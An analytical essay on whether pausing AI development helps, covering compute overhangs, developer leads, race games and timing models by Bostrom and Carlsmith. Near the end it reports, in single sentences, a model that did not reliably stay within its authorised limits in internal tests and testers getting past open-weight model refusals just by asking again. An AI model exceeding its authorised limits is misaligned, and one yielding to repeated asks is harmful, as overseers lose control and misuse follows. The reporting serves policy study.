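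Historical cases provide little evidence on whether progress catches up after a delay. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant looked at the tonnage of the great powers' navies between the world wars, when treaties limited warship building. There seemed to be an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. Even the American case is hard to interpret, because the country built much of its wartime fleet in response to the war and might have done so without any earlier treaty. A better comparison would be a technology that was growing steadily until an outside force halted it, but Stein-Perlman doubted that one existed.

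### How the restraint ends

An overhang does no harm while the restraint holds, but Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap on training might suddenly disappear. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a scare about a foreign rival. Developers might also evade it, which gets easier as chips become cheaper and more people can afford a run above the limit.

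Belrose thought that lifting the cap gradually would help but could not solve the whole problem, because the computing power that developers may legally use would still grow faster than if there had been no pause. If a pause lasts *t* years and the government releases the accumulated growth evenly over the next *s* years, growth in those years is 1 + *t*/*s* times its normal rate. Growth would therefore be three times as fast as normal if a ten-year pause were followed by a five-year release. A six-month pause followed by a two-year release would hardly cause a jump, since growth would be only 25% faster than normal.

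Belrose doubted that governments would keep to a careful timetable, because pressure to drop the cap quickly would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, argued that a pause with no end date would either collapse and release a very large overhang or need ever harsher international pressure to keep it going.

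Both warnings are good reasons to choose a different kind of limit. Stein-Perlman preferred checking each large training run for safety, or letting the cap rise gradually from the start. With a rising cap, developers keep building intermediate models, so there is less catching up to do at the end. However, the delay is shorter because training never stops.

### Why a jump might be worse

Belrose thought that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps. Belrose thinks alignment depends on repeated testing and correction. Steady progress preserves that cycle and lets people use well-tested older models to help check slightly stronger ones. After a jump, the new system might be far more capable than anything its developers could use to supervise it. Grace adds that steady progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead and seize power, and that people make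 better decisions when AI's abilities don't surprise them.

These are good arguments against a large jump, but they don't show how large a jump has to be before it outweighs the benefit of a pause. Two years of progress arriving in a single day would be alarming. If the same progress were spread over the two years after a pause, AI would advance at twice the normal rate, which is worse than normal but still leaves time for testing. Belrose's figure of 16 times applies to a ten-year halt, which would also give people ten years to prepare.

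### Delays that last, shrink or reverse

A pause can delay dangerous AI by the full length of the pause, delay it by less, or make it arrive earlier. Suppose capabilities rise by one step a year and AI becomes dangerous at step 10, so dangerous AI arrives in year 10 without a pause. The table gives the year it arrives with a two-year pause, depending on when the pause begins and how much of the lost progress developers recover immediately afterwards.

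| Start of pause | None recovered | Half recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | Year 12 | Year 11 | Year 10 |
| Year 9 | Year 12 | Year 11 | Year 11 |

If developers make up all the lost progress after a pause, an early pause may gain nothing, but a late one still gains a year because dangerous AI would have arrived during it. But capabilities would then jump from step 9 to step 11, and developers would never work with a system that is only just dangerous. A late pause is therefore the most valuable, yet a jump after it would also do the most harm, so lifting it gradually is especially important.

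Whether a delay lasts also depends on what is scarce. Astral Codex Ten reports an attempt to delay transformative AI in an online forecasting model that predicted it for 2040. Drastic limits on computing power pushed the date back to 2070 at most. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it illustrates how limiting the supply of chips could cause a lasting delay where limiting their use might not.

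No entry in the table is earlier than year 10. If developers only return to the path they would have followed, the overhang can at most cancel the delay. For dangerous AI to arrive earlier than it would have without the restraint, the restraint must also add something that would not otherwise have existed. For example, chips freed for experiments might lead to better methods, or a frightened government might pay for a crash programme after the restraint fails. Either could happen, but a critic who predicts earlier arrival has to argue for it separately.

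### Speeding up now to slow down later

Some people use the overhang argument to argue for building AI faster. In a February 2023 statement of OpenAI's plans, reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period between the first AGI and its far more powerful successors. Altman argued that if AGI came soon, there would be less unused computing power to speed up the takeoff, and companies would find it easier to coordinate.

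Readers disagreed about what this meant. One thought Altman had it backwards, because companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computing power, so AGI built very soon would have plenty of room to scale up. Another explained that if everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that a small cluster, or even a laptop, might be enough to run AGI. The first reader replied that AGI could be ten years away either because it takes ten years of continuous work or because people stop for ten years and then build it quickly. Altman's argument is much stronger in the second case, since continuous work uses up computing power as it becomes available.

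Others objected to the claim about coordination. One said that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and intensified the race between companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping but promises to do a great job of protecting the climate at an unspecified later date.

Altman then tried to raise money for new factories to make AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that more chips would add to the overhang he had warned about, and asked him to say whether he had changed his mind. One defence was that speeding up AI at any time before takeoff makes the takeoff slower. A commenter on the article replied that the end of takeoff could be brought closer without moving its start, which would make it faster. Factories that take years to build could have this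 effect if their chips become available only after takeoff has begun.

Using up one kind of overhang may also enlarge another, as *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explains. Suppose that takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability *K*, and that capability is computing power *H* multiplied by software efficiency *S*. If *H*<sub>max</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub> are the highest values that either can reach, then the room for growth when takeoff begins is:

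(*H*<sub>max</sub>/*H*) × (*S*<sub>max</sub>/*S*) = *H*<sub>max</sub>*S*<sub>max</sub>/*K*

The right-hand side is the same however developers reached *K*. If they used more chips to get there, their software could be less efficient, which leaves more software improvements to find. In the model, unused software efficiency contributes most to a fast takeoff, because there is a lot of it and AI can exploit it quickly. Building more chips early, as Altman wanted, could therefore make takeoff faster, as could a pause that holds back software while chips accumulate. The model is very simple, but it shows that a smaller stock of unused chips isn't necessarily safer.

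Grace separates two ideas that Altman's argument conflates. The first is that speeding up now makes progress slower later, whether or not anyone chooses to slow down. If the money available for chips grows by a fixed amount each year, a company that spends ahead of that growth will eventually run short, and the world will spend longer with AI that is informative but not yet catastrophic. The second is that people can slow AI only by a limited amount, such as the length of a leader's head start, and should save that slowdown for the end. Someone can accept the second idea without wanting to speed anything up today. Grace thinks both ideas are plausible but either could be wrong.

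### What early time is worth in late time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had reviewed a draft of OpenAI's statement, put numbers on the first idea in a comment on another LessWrong post. A reader in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quoted the comment as the best case for Altman's view. In his example, faster progress takes away one year now and adds back half a year later, when each year is twice as valuable. Dangerous AI then arrives six months sooner, but the time left is worth just as much.

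More generally, if a year near the end is worth *v* early years, losing one year now breaks even when it gives back 1/*v* years near the end. An early pause does the opposite, gaining one year now but losing *c* years near the end as developers catch up. Its net value, measured in early years, is 1 − *cv*. If *c* is half a year, the pause breaks even when *v* is 2, but when *v* is 5 it does as much harm as losing one and a half early years. Dangerous AI arrives six months later in both cases, so a pause can delay AI and still leave alignment researchers worse off.

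Christiano thought most of the safety work of early 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he allowed that the average difference might be smaller. If *v* is 5, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' guess, an early one-year pause does harm if it removes more than about ten weeks of end time. If *v* is 10, the limit is about five weeks.

An early pause whose effect shrinks can still be harmless, because *c* includes only the time lost near the end. In the example with steps, a pause in year 3 followed by immediate and complete recovery loses no time near the end. Developers jump from step 3 to step 5 and then take a year over each remaining step, as they would have without the pause. The loss is serious only if the effects of the pause are still speeding up progress when AI becomes dangerous, which could happen if developers took many years to work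 through a large stock of chips.

Christiano did not think his calculation justified speeding up in 2023. He believed faster progress had probably gone from good to bad, in expectation, around the time of GPT-3. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but it would then have been improving more slowly because developers would already have made the easy gains. People would have had more time to react to the danger and do useful safety research, but he thought that opportunity had gone by 2023.

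Nobody knows exactly when the critical period will begin, so it is hard to save a pause for it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof gives this as a reason to prefer measures that slow progress by an adjustable amount over an all-or-nothing pause. He warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen it, and may even shorten it.

Slowing down early can also make it harder to slow down later. *Slowing AI*, another post by Stein-Perlman, advises anyone who slows AI now to preserve the leading developers' head start. A temporary ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up, leaving the leaders less room to pause when time is most valuable. Raising the price of computing power would slow all developers about equally, and slowing the spread of ideas would mainly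 hold back those who are behind.

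## Who slows down and who catches up

Voluntary restraint, such as a cap on training, can let other developers catch up with the leaders, because appeals to safety mostly slow the people who listen to them. The selection problem is that if careful developers wait while others continue, the first to build dangerous AI may be one that is less careful about safety.

Astral Codex Ten points out that even a compulsory pause may hurt only the companies that care most about safety if governments enforce it badly, because those companies are also the most likely to obey. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and the governments of those countries to invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

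### How the 2022 authors answered

In their original post, Larsen and colleagues asked whether slowing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few similar developers might let a newer, less careful developer build AGI first, and they gave four replies.

They guessed that the established group was more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, although this depended a lot on when AGI would arrive. They also thought some measures could spread to newcomers. If outside audits became normal, talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided them, and governments might later make them compulsory. Other measures would both slow everyone and lengthen the lead, for example by making it harder for new companies to enter the field.

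They also replied that most of the danger comes from nobody knowing how to align AI, whoever builds it. They would therefore accept a higher chance that the wrong developer wins in return for a better chance that somebody solves alignment. They admitted that this was a trade-off, and Larsen thought it was the strongest argument against buying time.

An example with invented numbers shows when this last reply works. Suppose a careful leader faces a 50% chance of catastrophe if it builds dangerous AI now, and a pause would cut that to 40%. If its rival built the AI instead, the chance would be *r*. The pause gives the rival a probability *c* of building it first, so the overall risk becomes 0.4(1 − *c*) + *rc*. The pause therefore reduces the risk as long as *c* is below 0.1/(*r* − 0.4).

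If *r* is 90%, the pause is worthwhile only if the rival has less than a 20% chance of overtaking. If *r* is 60%, the limit is 50%. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader was before the pause, pausing does no harm even if the rival is certain to overtake. The reply therefore works when all developers are about equally unprepared, but fails when the careful developer has methods that work and its rival wouldn't use them. Safety research done during the pause could also lower *r* if the rival adopts it.

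Larsen and colleagues were more cautious about measures that slow only the leading company. They thought these could do a lot of good if the company was careful and well ahead, but wanted someone to first compare the time gained with the harm from a tighter race. They also asked strategists to work out how to tell if OpenAI was about to lose to a less careful company, and whether speeding up capabilities could ever be the right response.

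The commenter TW123 saw the same danger in telling the most careful people to slow down, and preferred to spread good safety habits, such as watching systems closely for unexpected behaviour and worrying about failures that nobody has seen yet. These habits help whoever is ahead, though they may not gain any time.

### Spending a lead

A careful developer that is ahead can pause and still finish first if it resumes in time. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The right length for the pause then seems to be "1.9999 years", which gives researchers as much time as possible without letting China win.

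A lead measured before the pause may not last as long as expected. If rivals work at their usual speed, a six-month lead lasts six months. If they hire the leader's frustrated staff, or raise more money because first place is within reach, they may progress 50% faster, and the same lead lasts four months. The leader also has to know how far behind its rivals are, including any whose work is secret, and when AI is about to become dangerous. Supporters of this kind of pause suggest making very conservative estimates of both.

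Carlsmith also argues that if every developer races to build a lead so that it can later pause to work on safety, none of them may get much of a lead. The racing would add to the pressure that made a pause necessary.

### How long the leads are

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, but the gap varied between four and fourteen months. An American developer that planned a seven-month pause based on that average would have lost its lead if the gap was only four months at the time.

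The gaps between American companies are much shorter. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the table uses that rate to convert points into months.

| Model | Developer | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1.6 | 1.4 |
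| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 6.6 | 5.7 |

OpenAI could have paused for about six weeks that spring before Google caught up. Even that is uncertain, because the error ranges for the American models overlap and the table leaves out unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues' guess of more than six months was for a group of developers. It is roughly right for the group's lead over Chinese companies, but no single member has anything like that lead over the others.

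Epoch AI also compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months, or 8 points, behind on average. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 8 points at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyberattack skills in October.

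In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar results from its own tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

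Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes a much smaller lead. According to Business Today (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a small percentage gap in scores can take months to close. But a developer deciding how long it can safely pause needs to know the gap in months.

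Some evidence suggests that the followers are less careful. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. These facts mainly concern misuse by people, and a company could be careless about misuse but careful about losing control of its models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks covered some closed models but apparently no open-weight ones, so that kind of scrutiny falls only on the leaders.

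### Catching up with fewer chips

Carlsmith explains that having more chips than its rivals protects a paused leader only temporarily, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the amount needed halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every *h* months, a rival with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power matches the paused leader after *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) months.

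| Computing power needed halves every | Rival with 10% of the leader's | Rival with 1% of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

Judging by recent models, a rival could catch up faster than the formula predicts. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and it came within two points of GPT-5 on the index. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 9% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. For a rival with that share, the formula's central estimate is about 28 months. For such a rival to match GPT-5 in the time that Moonshot took to get close, the computing power needed would have to halve every 1.6 months.

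That can't all be progress in algorithms. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may not have used its computing power very efficiently. Moonshot could also learn from what the leaders had published and from their models' answers. A paused leader would still provide this help if it kept selling its existing models. The help would bring rivals up to the leader's level but not past it.

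DeepSeek's models allow another rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from that December, each took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. V3.2 scored 5.3 points higher, a gain made in just over ten months. At that rate, DeepSeek would need about 16 months to close an 8-point gap with a leader that had stopped. If the true scores lie at the ends of Epoch AI's error ranges, it could take as little as eight months, or DeepSeek might not be catching up at all.

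Algorithms might improve at a different rate during a real pause. Carlsmith expects slower progress if fewer people work on them and have fewer chips for experiments. If the halving time doubled from 8 to 16 months, the rival with 10% would need 4.4 years to catch up. But AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress. The rival could also get more chips, which the formula leaves out. If the rival increased its computing power fivefold each year, as the leading developers have been doing, and the halving time stayed at 8 months, it would catch up in about ten months.

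Carlsmith suggests that governments could respond by tightening their limits on computing power over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, they would have to cut the limit by about 65% every year to keep that capability out of reach. The yearly cut would be about 81% if it halves every 5 months.

### Does a race force everyone to run?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each side then wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

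He imagines a race between two countries to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other country does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first shapes the world that follows. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere in value between one shaped by your country and one shaped by the other.

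To work this through, score extinction as 0, a world shaped by your country as 1, and a world shaped by the rival as *v*. Assume that the world after both countries wait is worth the average of 1 and *v*, and that each has an even chance of finishing first if both race. When *v* is 0.5, your country's expected scores are:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You race | 0.5 | 0.35 |

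A country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or waits. If the rival sees the game the same way, it is stable for both to race or for both to wait, and both countries prefer the outcome in which both wait. Neither needs an enforcer to keep it waiting, but each needs some confidence that the other will wait too. With these numbers, a country should wait if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will.

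The result depends heavily on how bad you think the rival's world would be. If *v* is 0.2, you need to be 84% confident that the rival will wait before waiting is your better choice. If *v* is below one ninth, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The time gained also has to reduce the danger. With *v* at 0.5, waiting together beats racing alone only if it brings the eventual risk below a third, so if researchers learned nothing during a pause, both countries would have a reason to abandon it.

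Carlsmith notes that waiting can be the best response even to a rival that races, if two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one. In this example, the risk when both race would have to exceed about 73% for waiting to be best.

Real governments may not share these beliefs. A player who thinks the risk of extinction is zero gets 1 from racing alone and 0.75 whether both sides race or both wait, so they gain nothing from an agreement to wait. Carlsmith concedes that one such player could make things worse than either game suggests. He still warns against assuming that rivals will race, because in a stag hunt, acting on that assumption can lead them to do so.

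### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

A low value of *v* is easiest to defend if the rival is a dictatorship. Carlsmith worries that restraint could help authoritarian states gain far more power through AI, in the worst case permanent military and economic dominance. A democracy might pass safety laws that authoritarian states don't match, or an international agreement might hold everyone back long enough for those states to catch up. On Epoch AI's figures, if the US paused and China didn't, China would close the average American lead in seven months.

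Carlsmith doubts the United States would accept international inspections. Such inspections could also leak the leader's methods. Any country running a secret project could use what its inspectors learned, which would shorten the pause for everyone.

Banned research on algorithms is also harder to detect than a new data centre. Carlsmith compares this with the ban on biological weapons, which had no effective way to check compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge bioweapons programme for many years despite the ban. Even countries that fear extinction might continue secret research on algorithms if they expected others to do the same.

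Some people dismiss the concern because they think extinction would be far worse than dictatorship, or because they doubt that any government could control a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks that neither reason justifies ignoring it and that debates about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. The second reason is somewhat relevant to his own example, since at least half of the races end in extinction whoever wins. But the winner's identity would be irrelevant only if both countries' projects carried a very high risk.

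One response is for democracies to lengthen their lead before they slow down. Carlsmith describes an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies that would restrict rivals' access to chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. This would give the coalition more time to pause, but it would also concentrate power in the coalition. A treaty that froze every country in its present position would protect the lead too, but only if countries could detect cheating.

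### What happened when developers held back in 2026

Anthropic changed its rules on pausing in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Pausing only when it has such a lead guards against the selection problem, but if the leading companies are only weeks apart, Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead to pause.

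Both companies nonetheless held back some work that summer, after security incidents involving their own models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Because each company had its own incidents, the timing doesn't show that either was following the other.

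OpenAI stopped more of its training in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). It had presumably trained most or all of that model before OpenAI's September pause, so the launch shows that a rival carried on but not that it benefited from the pause.

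Rivals did sometimes match each other's promises. That same month, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But when Anthropic delayed its next model in November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits instead of a matching delay. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, which may be why OpenAI was more willing to match that commitment.

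If rivals did gain from these pauses, the gain would be hard to detect. At 14 points a year, they would gain about half a point on Epoch AI's index during a two-week pause and about 1.6 points during a six-week pause. The error range for GPT-5.5 alone is ten points wide. A clear test would need one leading company to stop for longer than its lead while the others continued, and Anthropic's policy now rules out Anthropic being that company.

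## The costs of a delay that works

A delay can do harm even if every developer slows down, nobody cheats and progress doesn't rebound afterwards. People go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and a war or a pandemic could happen in the meantime. A delay is worth having only if it reduces the expected harm from AI by more than it increases the expected harm from these other dangers.

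### When waiting pays

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Delay gives researchers time to make the step safer, but state risks keep accumulating in the meantime, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have removed most of them.

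That suggests waiting another year is worthwhile if AI risk falls during that year by an amount greater than the background risk, meaning the yearly risk of death or catastrophe from everything else.

The rule depends on how fast AI risk is falling, not on how high it is. If background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile when AI risk is 5% and falling by a point a year, but not when it is 60% and no research can reduce it, although a risk that high may be a reason never to build the AI. The level of risk still limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. A 1% risk can fall by at most one point in total, which justifies at most ten years of waiting at the same background risk. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would keep it in place for a risk of 1% or less, or until there is a formal proof of safety, without asking how quickly AI is getting safer.

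McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. For other dangers, McAleese used estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, which puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century and from all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Adding climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year, roughly one three-hundredth of the reduction McAleese expected from a year of alignment research.

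Future technologies make the comparison closer. McAleese thought the strongest argument for hurrying was that synthetic biology might one day allow almost anyone to cause a catastrophe, and that people might not cope without a superintelligence's help. Carlsmith starts from Ord's estimate of about 6% per century for all risks other than AI and rounds it up to 10% per century, or 0.1% a year, which is still only a tenth of McAleese's one percentage point.

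The one-point figure is the weakest number in the calculation, since nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. McAleese called it very uncertain but argued that a tenfold error would hardly matter, because the risks being compared differ by far more than that. This is true for asteroids, but if Carlsmith's background figure is right, a tenfold error would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

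### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for the people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying the launch isn't safe either.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases expected lifespan when:

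(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Commenters on the paper objected that a badly aligned AI, or a few people in control of a well-aligned one, could make life worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% limit would fall to about 49%.

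Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch they die at a rate *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400. The probability of catastrophe, *p*, falls by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

*rp* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

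The left side is the yearly fall in AI risk. The right side is the yearly death rate, counted only for cases where AI would have gone well, minus a small term for the time people live while they wait. It is therefore best to launch when *p* has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| AI risk falls each year by | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
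|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its level | No wait | No wait | No wait | 17 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait before launching AI ranges from zero to more than nine years, depending on how quickly the risk falls. It is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress doesn't justify the deaths that occur during the wait, and very fast progress soon leaves little more to gain. The best time to launch can come before AI is safe. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, it is still about 19% at that point.

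Bostrom then refines the case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, where the best wait is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the centuries they stand to gain count for less, and the best wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it shrinks to 6.7 years. Finally, an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects a thousand. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. With the amount of caution he takes from health economics, the best wait is about 8.4 years.

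Dropping the assumption that safety improves steadily makes a bigger difference. Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months after an AGI-ready system exists, for the same reasons that make end time valuable. He expects fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several more, and very little after that. Under this pattern, the best plan is usually to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and in many of his scenarios also to reach that point sooner than we otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Both parts of this advice depend on a pattern of progress that Bostrom assumed and did not measure.

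He also models safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

All these results count only people now alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it have other effects.

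### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate and accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If readers object that launching early is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and put off considering future generations until later, when it may be too late.

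The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in his title and abstract, but he presents the surgery analogy and the harbour slogan without it, and they are easier to remember than the models.

Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore what they want. He expects that an average person, offered a life of a thousand years at some risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would find the question absurd. He argues that nobody should gamble with other people's lives this way without informed consent, which he thinks requires at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent. The objection would hold even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a patient may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life.

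Häggström is especially alarmed that immediate launch can be the best option even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic timing model, this happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current level each year. At that rate, waiting barely lowers the risk, and the only real alternative to launching is never to build superintelligence.

Bostrom told commenters with similar complaints that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, or as his own view all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one. He added that voters and governments usually act on even narrower concerns, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone people who might live in future millennia. His earlier papers counted all possible future people equally, which is even further from how governments decide, and he asked whether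 critics would condemn those papers too.

One commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. Bostrom agreed that people want their children to have good lives, which favours waiting, but pointed out that they also want their parents to live. His reply addresses only people's concern for their families. Someone may also want humanity to continue after her own death, and counting only her remaining years leaves out what she would lose in an extinction.

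### Counting the future as well

Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people is a serious moral omission, but he applies the same kind of reasoning to civilisation as a whole. Extinction from another cause would end civilisation as death ends a person's life, and safe superintelligence might reduce both risks. If it eliminated them, waiting would be worthwhile for individuals when AI risk fell by more than about 0.75 percentage points a year, and for civilisation when it fell by more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

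The world's actual death rate is about 0.75% a year, or 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out why Bostrom's 2.5% is so much higher, but he believes it is too high. It is probably higher because Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate, whereas real death rates are low in youth and rise steeply with age. At 2.5%, 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times what Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Using a constant 0.75% in Bostrom's basic timing model lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right figure for the wait is probably between the two.

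The two break-evens combine into one if future people get a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and people now alive get 1 − *w*. A year's delay then breaks even if AI risk falls by 0.75 − 0.65*w* percentage points. Suppose AI risk is 20% and each year of work removes a twentieth of what remains. The first year removes one percentage point, and each later year removes less.

| Weight on future people | Yearly fall needed | How long waiting pays | AI risk at that point |
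|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 points | 6 years | 15% |
| 50% | 0.43 points | 17 years | 8.5% |
| 90% | 0.17 points | 35 years | 3.3% |
| 100% | 0.10 points | 45 years | 2% |

In this case, the weight given to future people affects only the length of the delay, but it can also determine whether a delay does any good. If each year removed only a fiftieth of the risk, the first year would remove 0.4 percentage points. Waiting that year would do net harm if only people now alive count, but net good if future people get more than about 54% of the weight.

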